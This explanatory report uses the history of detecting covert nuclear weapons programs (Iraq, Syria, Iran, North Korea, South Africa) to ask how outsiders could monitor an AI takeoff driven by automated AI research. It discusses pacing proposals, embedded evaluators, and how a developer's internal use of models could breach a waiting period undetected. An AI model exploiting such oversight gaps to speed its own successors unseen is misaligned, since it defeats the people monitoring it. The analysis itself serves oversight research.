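# What the detection of secret nuclear and biological weapons programs teaches about monitoring an AI takeoff

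## What observers look for, and why AI raises the same question

If AI research began to speed itself up, would people outside the companies involved notice in time to respond? Governments have faced a similar question about each other's weapons since the 1940s. Some states have run covert nuclear or biological weapons programs, deliberately hiding their existence, purpose or scale, and other states and international inspectors have tried to find them. Outsiders often found the plants that make nuclear material, but they tended to find work on the weapon itself late. Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of the Soviet biological program, hid its scale and purpose for about fifteen years.

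### Takeoff and what could drive it

A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the older term, "intelligence explosion", and describes it roughly as a period when advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. Its co-authors include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate this research.

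Physical buildout and software progress could both drive a takeoff. Physical buildout means more AI chips, more data centers to house them and more electricity to run them. Software progress is the improvement that comes from better algorithms, data and training methods, without more chips. Developers can put an improved AI system to work on the next round of research almost at once, as Chan and colleagues point out, while new hardware takes years to manufacture and build. A fast takeoff would therefore depend mainly on software, with AI systems enlarging the effective research workforce and that workforce building better AI systems, which would enlarge it further.

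Such a loop can also die out, because each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. Chan and colleagues measure this balance with the returns to research effort, *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because research labor grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, and fades if *r* is below 1. They take central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from earlier work on three subfields of AI, though for two of the three the plausible range reaches well below 1. At the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after roughly 17 months. The calculation assumes that AI systems do all of the research and that shortages of data or computing power never slow them down, so it is better read as an illustration of how fast progress could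 become than as a forecast.

### Why nuclear material gives a program away

At its simplest, a nuclear weapons program has to produce fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and turn it into a working weapon, a stage known as weaponization. For uranium, production means enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a separate plant extracts it from the used fuel.

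*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes getting the uranium or plutonium as the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon, with design and assembly relatively simple by comparison. It is also the easiest step for outsiders to monitor. Both materials are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track, and producing them in quantity requires industrial plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs around the world, concentrates on these materials because they can be tracked and a state cannot build a bomb without them, even if it has a design.

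Seeing an enrichment plant does not establish what it is for, because the equipment is dual-use, meaning usable for both peaceful and prohibited purposes. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for weapons.

The problem is greater with biological weapons programs, which develop and produce disease-causing microbes or toxins. They need no rare, radioactive ingredient that an inspector could count, and nearly all of their equipment is dual-use, since vaccine factories also need fermenters and secure laboratories.

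AI's nearest counterpart to fissile material is compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, but how closely the two compare is unsettled. Researchers use compute to test their ideas, and the limited data that Chan and colleagues cite suggest that software improvements alone could not sustain a takeoff if those tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. In that case, observers could monitor the limiting resource by watching chips and data centers. But if small experiments are enough, a developer could make substantial progress with the chips it already has, without constructing new buildings that observers could photograph. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that more data is needed to settle the question.

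### Signatures, errors and deadlines

Observers detect a hidden activity by its signatures, which are outward traces such as heat, construction, purchases or emissions. A signature alone seldom reveals the purpose of the activity. Baker cites an IAEA report on Syria, whose atomic energy agency had bought large amounts of the mineral barite. Syria told inspectors that the barite was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. The purchase would have meant little if Syria had not given an explanation that the documents contradicted. Baker thinks compulsory self-reporting helps even when states lie, in part because detailed lies are easier to detect.

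Some signatures remain ambiguous even when experts examine them closely. In early 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating how many on-site inspections to allow each year to compensate. The Soviet Union had offered three, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats both figures as political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, since neither came from the seismology. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

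Observers can miss a real program or raise a false alarm about one that does not exist. An observer who reports on weaker evidence will have fewer misses but more false alarms, and only better evidence reduces both. Baker reports that the IAEA's standard for the most sensitive nuclear material at declared facilities is a 90% chance of detecting a diversion, so the system tolerates some misses even at sites inspectors already know. Baker gives no such figure for secret sites, where detection often depends on espionage and other methods whose success rate is hard to quantify.

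With AI, it is less clear what would count as either mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems must now do a growing share of research just to keep progress at its current pace. That share seems the obvious thing to watch, but anyone who announced a takeoff based on it alone might be raising a false alarm. Chan and colleagues call defining an intelligence explosion in measurable terms "tricky" and leave it to future work. Two observers with the same data could therefore disagree about whether one had begun.

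Detection also has to come early enough for someone to act on it. The IAEA aims to inspect often enough to catch a diversion of material before the state could finish building a weapon. A takeoff would have no such fixed deadline. On the figures Chan and colleagues use, a six-month investigation would span fewer than two doublings of software quality if it started at the outset, and more than five if it started a year later. A detection method that was fast enough at first could therefore be too slow later, when its results mattered most.

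### Warning and two kinds of verification

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often run together three different jobs.

Warning means noticing a dangerous development in time to act, whether or not it breaks a rule. Intelligence services do this constantly, without asking permission. States can also agree to warn each other, and Daley explores how that might work between the United States and China. In Daley's test case, each side must declare in advance any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, and submit it to monitoring. Both could go on developing AI. Daley calls this bargain weaker than a cap on capabilities but still useful, because it makes surprise less damaging. But Daley acknowledges that a country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to tell its rival anything.

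Verification means checking whether a party keeps to an agreed rule. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026, written with James McKeon) separates the two main forms of nuclear verification by where the checking happens. One is the IAEA's work inside a state, to establish that a civilian nuclear energy program really is civilian. The state declares its material and facilities, and inspectors test the declaration. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists three things the agency tries to detect in states that have accepted full inspection: declared material going missing, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. The IAEA promises credible assurance and says that absolute assurance is impossible. Its glossary defines diversion to include material removed "for purposes unknown" as well as for weapons, so inspectors do not have to prove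 what a state meant to do with it.

To verify an arms control treaty, the states that are party to it watch each other and judge whether what they see fits what they agreed, for example on the number of missiles each may deploy. How closely they watch varies widely. Baker recounts that under some of the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, teams of 30 monitors lived beside the other side's missile assembly plants and checked what came out of the gates. Nuclear test bans, by contrast, rely mostly on distant sensors, including a network of about 300 stations.

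Panda and McKeon criticize writers on AI for switching freely between the two forms of verification. A government that checks how companies on its own territory use their chips is doing something like the IAEA's job. If the United States and China checked each other, they would be using the other form, which raises fears of espionage. Panda and McKeon argue that in nuclear history, the main obstacles to both forms were more political than technical.

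Either form needs a rule and, usually, a declaration to check. Few rules or declarations exist yet for automated AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators the companies must report. So for now, outsiders who want to know whether a takeoff has started are mostly limited to warning.

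### The calls for pacing in 2026

Several proposals made in the second half of 2026 would change that. On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it, and by August 2 Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, should the need arise, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wanted these tools because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to the full text that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

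People use "pacing" loosely. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* uses it to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction. Under any definition, someone has to be able to tell how fast development is going. Experts Nolan interviewed said the companies want government-backed arrangements that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

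Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the most detail on the mechanics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed that each company take in embedded evaluators, outside staff with the kind of access that employees have, and called this the key step for making any commitment verifiable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation based on five principles, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

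The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The length of the resulting delay is disputed. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the rule to an existing model of takeoff. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait, and it is nearly as good.

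The length of the delay matters less to an outside observer than where a breach would happen. The waiting period restricts internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models inside the company. A company could therefore break the rule without buying chips, putting up a building or releasing a product. To stop a breach rather than prove it afterwards, an outsider would have to learn of it within the waiting period, which is two weeks at Anthropic.

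Some evidence from inside AI companies already exists. In October Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times reported. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics for tracking such changes and assigns companies, governments and outside research groups roles in developing them. The most informative records, such as internal productivity figures and logs of changes to code, belong to the companies. If a company or state refused to share them, outsiders would have to rely on signatures again.

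## Case histories: enrichment plants and reactors

Enrichment plants and reactors are the easiest parts of a nuclear weapons program to find, but inspectors and intelligence agencies found several of them late or saw them without recognizing what they were. The table covers five that came to light between 1991 and 2010. The disclosure dates are firm, but most of the construction dates are less certain because they come from satellite images that analysts reexamined later or from what the host government told visitors.

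| Site | When building began | What outsiders noticed, and who noticed it | How close it was to operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya, Iraq (electromagnetic enrichment) | Later 1980s, after research that began around 1982 | Very little before the 1991 Gulf War. A defector and IAEA inspectors exposed it in mid-1991 | The first machines had been running since 1990 |
| Natanz, Iran (centrifuge enrichment) | Around 2000 | An Iranian exile group named the site in August 2002. Analysts in Washington identified it as an enrichment plant that December | Not yet enriching. In February 2003 IAEA visitors saw about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant |
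| Al Kibar, Syria (reactor) | Around 2001 | U.S. analysts noticed the building but could not tell its purpose. In spring 2007 photographs from inside showed a reactor | Nearly finished. Israel bombed it in September 2007 |
| Fordow, Iran (centrifuge enrichment) | 2007 by Iran's account. Satellite images suggested earlier work | U.S., British and French agencies watched it for years. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, days before the three governments made it public | Under construction, with no centrifuges in place that October |
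| Yongbyon, North Korea (centrifuge enrichment) | April 2009, by North Korea's account | North Korea showed it to the American physicist Siegfried Hecker in November 2010 | About 2,000 centrifuges in place. Hecker's hosts said they were running, which Hecker could not confirm |

### Unseen, or seen and misread

In at least three of the five cases, outsiders could see the building and did not know what it was for.

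Iraq's engineers had chosen electromagnetic enrichment, which uses large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had enriched uranium this way for the Hiroshima bomb and then dropped the method as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for it. When the air war began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later identified more than 20. An IAEA team walked through the damaged plant at Tarmiya that May and could not work out what it had made. Inspectors learned the plant's purpose in June, after a defector had described the program and they had photographed trucks carrying equipment away. Iraq admitted to the program in July.

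American analysts noticed a large building near the Euphrates in Syria some time before 2007, but they could not tell from its exterior that it held a reactor. They learned that from photographs taken inside, which Israel had obtained. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. By then Israel had destroyed it, Syria had cleared the ground, and inspectors had visited the site once.

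Yongbyon was one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. American satellites had photographed it since the 1980s, and IAEA inspectors were stationed there until North Korea expelled them in April 2009. Nineteen months later, North Korean officials led Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to a window overlooking a modern centrifuge hall that no government had announced. The hall was in a building that outsiders already knew from its earlier use.

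The IAEA did not know about Fordow, but American officials said in 2009 that they had followed the site for several years before they were confident that it was an enrichment plant. They had not disclosed what they knew in the meantime, so the inspectors checking Iran's declarations lacked information that three governments held.

Natanz comes closest to being a site that nobody had publicly noticed, though accounts differ over how much Western agencies already knew. The exile group that named it described it as a plant for making nuclear fuel. Four months later, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, matched the site to satellite photographs and identified it as an enrichment plant.

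Analysts used overhead photographs to decide where to look, but they usually needed someone to tell them what the photographs showed. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a study for the U.S. National Academies, takes the similar view that the surest way to find a hidden store of weapons or material is through a person who knows about it. To make such people more likely to come forward, the council discussed laws that would require citizens to report violations to an international commission and protect those who did, an idea known as societal verification. It also noted that a government could screen its staff for loyalty but could never be certain that they would stay loyal.

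### How safeguards work

The IAEA found none of the five sites through its routine inspections. That is less surprising once one knows what those inspections were for.

A state must declare its nuclear material and the design of each facility, including the layout and how material flows through it. Inspectors use the design to decide where to measure, and they divide the facility into areas with separate material accounts.

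In material accounting, inspectors take the amount of material an area held at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there at the end. They call any difference "material unaccounted for". Some of it is innocent. For example, material collects in pipes and equipment, and the IAEA acknowledges that this residue is hard to measure.

In an enrichment plant, inspectors can run the same check on uranium-235, the isotope that matters. The National Research Council gives the example of a plant that takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium. About 4 kilograms leave as highly enriched uranium and 996 as depleted uranium. The feed contains 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, so the two outputs together must contain the same amount, with 3.6 kilograms in the enriched uranium and 3.5 in the depleted uranium. If the operator's figures do not add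 up, someone has to explain why.

During an inspection, inspectors count items, weigh and sample material, compare the operator's records with the state's reports, and check that the building still matches its design. Between visits, they leave cameras running and seals on containers so that they can later tell whether anyone has moved or opened something. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record is interrupted, inspectors have to measure all the material again, and they can do that only if they know where it is.

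### What counts as timely

The IAEA has had to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it must notice. It measures the amount in significant quantities, each roughly enough material that the possibility of someone making a bomb can't be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For uranium below that level, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, since the state would still have to enrich it.

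The measure of speed starts from conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, and one to three weeks for pure chemical compounds of either. It estimates one to three months for material still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

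*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's guideline that detection time should roughly match conversion time, which is the time needed to turn nuclear material into weapon components. Discovering within a few weeks that material is missing is therefore timely for low-enriched uranium but too late for plutonium metal. Inspectors may take longer in a state where the IAEA has already concluded that there is no undeclared material.

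These estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state has already built and tested its conversion plant and finished every non-nuclear component of the weapon. Few states would be that well prepared, but the IAEA cannot reliably detect such preparations, so it plans as if they were complete.

A state could also take the material slowly. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a whole significant quantity is taken at once, from protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. Frequent inspections are the main protection against abrupt diversion. Inspectors may detect protracted diversion when they balance the material accounts for the whole period.

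### The gap that Iraq exposed

All of this helps only if the inspectors are in the right building. During the 1980s, IAEA staff visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research center about twice a year to check the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared, and they found it where it should have been. Iraqi scientists were doing undeclared enrichment research in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine reason to enter.

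The inspectors checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but they had little means of checking whether it was complete. Baker finds that this older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although in each case outsiders discovered the weapons program, or the state gave it up, before it produced a weapon. Iraq came close enough to a weapon that governments agreed to strengthen the rules.

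South Africa showed the IAEA early on what it would take to check that a country's declaration was complete. In March 1993 its president announced that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Inspectors could easily confirm that the declared uranium was in storage. To find out whether there was more, they used the enrichment plant's old operating records to recalculate its output day by day, and they interviewed people who had worked there. They concluded that the declaration was consistent with what the plant could have made, to within 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which was about 5% of the stock and close to one significant quantity. The agency could do no better, even though the program was small, the government cooperated and inspectors could go anywhere relevant.

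The same year, the IAEA started work on new measures to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This work led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign in addition to its basic safeguards agreement. Under the protocol, the state tells the IAEA much more, including about some facilities that hold no nuclear material and about its exports of specialized equipment, and inspectors can visit more places. Baker notes that the protocol makes it politically much easier to inspect a suspect site. Tips about where to look still come largely from national intelligence agencies, which give them voluntarily.

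The IAEA can vouch only for the nuclear material a state has declared, unless the state also has an Additional Protocol in force. If it does, the agency may eventually draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use. By the IAEA's count, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force in 2024. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them. For 61 others, it had not yet done enough checking to draw a conclusion beyond the declared material.

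It is hard to judge from the five cases how well the protocol works against a determined government, because it was rarely in force where it was needed. Syria had no such protocol, and North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Iran applied the protocol provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006, after Natanz had become public and before most of the construction at Fordow. Baker reports no known major failure of the system with the protocol in force, but also only a few known attempts to cheat it, and any failures that were never discovered would be missing from this record.

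The rule on when a state must report a new facility also changed. A state used to have to give the IAEA the facility's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could spend years building an enrichment plant without breaking the rule. Natanz was under this old rule when the exile group named it. The revised rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to report as soon as it decides to build. Iran accepted the revision in 2003 and announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old rule, but the IAEA said Iran could not do that on its own. As a result, they disagreed in 2009 about whether Iran had declared Fordow late.

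The change moved the warning from the end of construction to the beginning. An AI rule that covered only finished models would leave a similar gap, because a developer could do most of the work before having to report anything to outsiders.

### Why a reactor gives off more signs than a centrifuge plant

Three of the five sites were centrifuge plants, partly because these are physically easier to hide than reactors. The National Research Council compared a reactor and a centrifuge plant that could each make ten significant quantities a year. The reactor would produce about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and would have to release it into the surroundings, where infrared sensors on satellites could detect it. The centrifuge plant would draw about 300 kilowatts of electricity, roughly one eight-hundredth as much, and have a floor area of about 10,000 square meters. Many ordinary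 commercial buildings are that large and use that much power.

The council concluded that hiding plutonium production was "practically impossible", while a small centrifuge plant would be much easier to conceal. It considered older gaseous diffusion plants, which enrich uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, hard to hide because they are enormous and need a lot of power. How easily an enrichment program can be hidden thus depends heavily on the method, and the move to centrifuges eliminated much of what satellites could detect.

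The supply chain is easier to detect. Either of the council's two facilities would need 40 to 80 tons of natural uranium a year, along with chemical plants to process it. Satellites can easily identify mines and mills, and intelligence agencies may pick up secret imports. An observer who cannot recognize the enrichment plant may still notice that uranium is being diverted.

The council's confidence about reactors is better justified for those in operation than for those under construction. American analysts had pictures of the Syrian reactor at Al Kibar for some time before they knew what it was. A reactor's most dependable signature is its waste heat, which it gives off only after it starts up, and Al Kibar never started up. That signature would have appeared only after years of construction. It would still have left some time to respond, because fuel has to spend months in a reactor before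 anyone can extract useful plutonium from it.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, also attribute past detection to scarce material and visible plants, but they see technology now helping both detection and evasion. Commercial satellites photograph much of the world daily, and newer thermal sensors may pick up heat even from some enrichment plants. But advances in manufacturing and AI could make a weapons program smaller and less dependent on scarce experts. Their model gives detection a starting score of 50 and evasion a starting score of 20, but these values are assumptions chosen to reflect current expert opinion.

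Detection of secret nuclear programs has improved in steps, usually after a failure. The discovery of Iraq's program led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan's smuggling network led governments to start combining trade and shipping data. Monitoring that improves only after it misses something is adequate only if the miss is survivable.

### Iran's uranium since June 2025

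The main uncertainty about Iran in 2026 concerns material that inspectors had already found and measured. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its governing board dated June 4, puts Iran's stock of enriched uranium on June 13, 2025 at 9,874.9 kilograms. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to up to 60%, and the agency had verified all but 8 kilograms of that. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to around 90%.

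The Jerusalem Post reported that, by the IAEA's definition, about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% is theoretically enough for one bomb if a state enriches it further. That amount contains about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which the IAEA calls a significant quantity. By that measure, Iran's stock came to roughly ten significant quantities.

On June 13, 2025, Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined on June 22. Inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all of them. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. A second round of American and Israeli attacks began on February 28, 2026.

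The IAEA reported in June 2026 that it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. During the period the report covered, its inspectors had entered only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Bomb damage does not fully explain this lack of access. The agency lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect, and inspectors had no access to the ten that are not at Bushehr.

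Some of the loss predates the war, because Iran stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1 in February 2021. Inspectors have had no access since then to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges, so the IAEA cannot say how many Iran has. The IAEA also says that, until Iran applies the protocol again, it cannot offer credible assurance that the country has no undeclared material or activities.

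Satellites still provide images, but as at Al Kibar, it is hard to tell from them what the activity is for. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Inspectors could not go and ask about the activity, and Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that they did not know what the work at several bombed sites was for.

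In a reversal of the earlier cases, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, but inspectors have never seen it. They had planned to visit on June 13, the day the bombing started. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency told member states in November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels. Verification normally begins with a declaration, but so far inspectors know little about this plant beyond the fact that Iran declared it.

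The gap is very large by the agency's own definition of timely. Iran's 60% uranium was stored as a gas compound, uranium hexafluoride, which has a conversion time of one to three weeks. By November 2026 inspectors had not verified the stock for about 17 months, so a safeguards system designed to detect a loss within weeks had no way to detect one at all. The conversion time assumes that every other part of the work was ready, so Iran would not necessarily have been able to build a weapon in three weeks.

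In its November report, the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency lacked the evidence to rule out diversion, but it did not accuse Iran of having moved the uranium to a weapons program. Iran denies seeking a bomb, and told the agency in February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

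The United States, Britain, France and Germany dispute that. In a joint statement of November 19, they accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited the repeated assurance of the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, that no technical obstacle was keeping inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

The response was also slow. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on June 12, 2025, over earlier failures to explain undeclared material and activities. The agency's statute requires the board to report such a finding to the UN Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the same four countries, describes how the board repeatedly postponed the report to give Iran time to change course. The board made the referral in September 2026, 15 months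 after the finding. Throughout that time, Grossi regularly reported to its members what the inspectors could no longer see.

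## Case histories: work on the weapon itself

Past cases give inspectors little reason to expect that they would notice a state turning nuclear material into a weapon, which makes Iran's unverified uranium more worrying. Iran did most of its known weaponization work before the end of 2003, and some 15 years later outsiders were still learning how far it had got, mostly from documents that governments had obtained and passed on.

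### Why weaponization leaves few signatures

Weaponization takes a few hundred people, some workshops and a lot of computing, whereas enriching uranium takes tons of it and a hall full of machines. Engineers do much of the design work by calculation, which looks like any other office work from outside.

The buildings also reveal little. Assembly plants have usually been distinctive, but the National Research Council attributes this largely to safety features, such as the reinforced rooms at the Pantex plant in Texas. The work doesn't strictly require these features, so an observer can't count on recognizing an assembly plant in a satellite photograph.

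South Africa's weapons program reportedly employed about 1,000 people over its lifetime and never more than 300 at once, while the country's uranium mines, chemical plants and enrichment works probably employed thousands. A weapons workforce of that size is hard to spot from above, but it is also hard to keep quiet, and the council points out that a single defector could be enough to expose a program.

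Purchases and tests do leave traces, but these usually have a possible innocent explanation. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) includes a typical exchange. Inspectors asked Iran about an enquiry it had made for a high-speed camera. Iran confirmed the enquiry but said that the camera was for a conventional purpose and that it never bought one. The agency had received no further information about it since 2011.

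Material accounting, the IAEA's main tool, does not help much at this stage. Member states had told the agency that Iran's weapons program had kilograms of natural uranium metal available but had not used it. In 2011 inspectors found a possible discrepancy of several kilograms in the records of an Iranian laboratory, and in 2014 they decided it fell within normal measurement error. The agency judged that any nuclear material the program might have had would have been too little to show up in the accounts.

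### What outsiders learned about Iran, and when

Most public knowledge of Iran's weapon work comes from four releases. In December 2007 the U.S. government published the key judgments of a secret intelligence estimate. *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013) reconstructs how analysts reached them. The IAEA (2011) set out its own evidence in an annex to a report for its governing board, and issued its final assessment in 2015. In 2018 Israel announced that it had taken part of Iran's archive. A group from Harvard examined some of the files in Israel, and *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) describes what they saw.

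The table counts the delay from fall 2003, when Iran halted the main effort.

| Release | What was new | Years after the halt | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. estimate, 2007 | Iran had stopped its weapons program in fall 2003 | 4 | Secret intelligence, much of it from the first half of 2007 |
| IAEA annex, 2011 | How Iran had organized the work, and signs that some of it had continued | 8 | Documents from one member state, information from more than ten others, and the IAEA's own interviews and research |
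| IAEA final assessment, 2015 | A judgment that the work had not gone beyond studies, with no credible sign of any after 2009 | 12 | The earlier evidence, plus Iran's answers, meetings and site visits |
| Iranian archive, 2018 | An approved plan to build five weapons, and much more progress than the IAEA had found | More than 14 | Iran's own files, which Israeli agents took from a warehouse |

### The 2007 estimate and its footnote

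In 2005 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. According to Treverton, they were about to repeat that judgment in June 2007 when a collection effort begun several years earlier started to produce new information. Analysts spent the following months checking the new information against the old, and considered whether Iran had planted it. They concluded, again with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003.

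The agencies therefore took about four years to notice that the work had stopped. Critics asked how long they would take to notice a restart, and the analysts themselves were not sure they would detect one quickly. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council, which produced the estimate, had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire program, because of gaps in the intelligence.

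Much of the public argument ignored a footnote to the first sentence. In it the agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponization, and covert uranium conversion and enrichment, but not the conversion and enrichment that Iran had declared. This definition excluded the plant at Natanz, although Iran had made significant progress in installing centrifuges there that year. The agencies still thought that Iran would probably be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015.

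By this definition, Iran had stopped its weapons program while moving closer to being able to build a weapon. The day after the release, Clawson (2007) wrote in *How Much Does Weaponization Matter?* that Iran had only reordered the steps, which did not slow it "by a single day". The Heritage Foundation's *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* called the definition extremely narrow. Treverton defends the analysts' methods but accepts part of the criticism. He thinks the key judgments should have explained that the supply of material would determine how fast Iran could get a weapon, because the engineering of the weapon itself was well understood.

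The omission had consequences. President George W. Bush wrote that momentum for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese, even though the agencies thought international pressure had caused the halt. Anyone who reports whether AI research is speeding itself up will need a definition that readers can't overlook.

### What the IAEA pieced together

The IAEA had seen much of its evidence years before it published the details. In 2005 it learned of a collection of more than 1,000 pages from a member state, including letters, reports, videos and engineering drawings. It shared some of this with Iran in 2008. In a 117-page reply, Iran confirmed some of the names, places and organizations but dismissed the allegations as based on forged documents and fabricated data.

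The IAEA checked whether its sources agreed, because it could not settle the matter by visiting a plant. More than ten other states supplied information on purchases, travel and finances. The agency added satellite images, published papers and conversations with people involved, including a member of the smuggling network that had helped Iran with centrifuges. It found the information consistent and "overall, credible".

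Some of that agreement is weaker support than it looks. *Iran's Nuclear Ambitions*, from the London defense institute RUSI, attributes the similarities between the annex and the 2007 American estimate to common sources. If so, the second document did not independently confirm the first. RUSI also asked why the agency had waited until 2011 to compile intelligence that it and the main governments had held for years. For at least part of the eight-year delay, then, officials had much of the evidence but had not told the public.

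The IAEA believed it had a good understanding of Iran's activities up to the end of 2003. It was less sure about later years because it had less information. Member states said that senior Iranian officials ordered a halt to the work in late 2003 and that staff stayed on to record what their projects had achieved. The agency also had indications that some of the work later resumed under new organizations.

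In July 2015, alongside the wider nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA agreed to try to resolve the open questions by December. Iran sent written explanations in August, and inspectors held meetings and visited sites in September and October. Iran still denied ever having had a coordinated weapons program, but it confirmed a significant part of what the agency knew about the organizations involved.

Amano (2015) acknowledged in *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the agency could not reconstruct every detail. The agency still concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, which had not advanced beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of some relevant skills. It judged that the activities after 2003 were not part of a coordinated effort.

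### What the archive added

Three years later, the archive cast doubt on both of those limits. Israel had removed about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files, which its officials estimated to be a fifth of the archive. The files, as Israeli officials presented them to the Harvard group, showed that Iran had completed a weapon design by the time of the halt and was preparing to manufacture it. They also showed that the program's leaders had met to decide which research should continue, some of it openly and some in secret. Arnold and colleagues write that the 2015 assessment of Iran's progress "was not correct".

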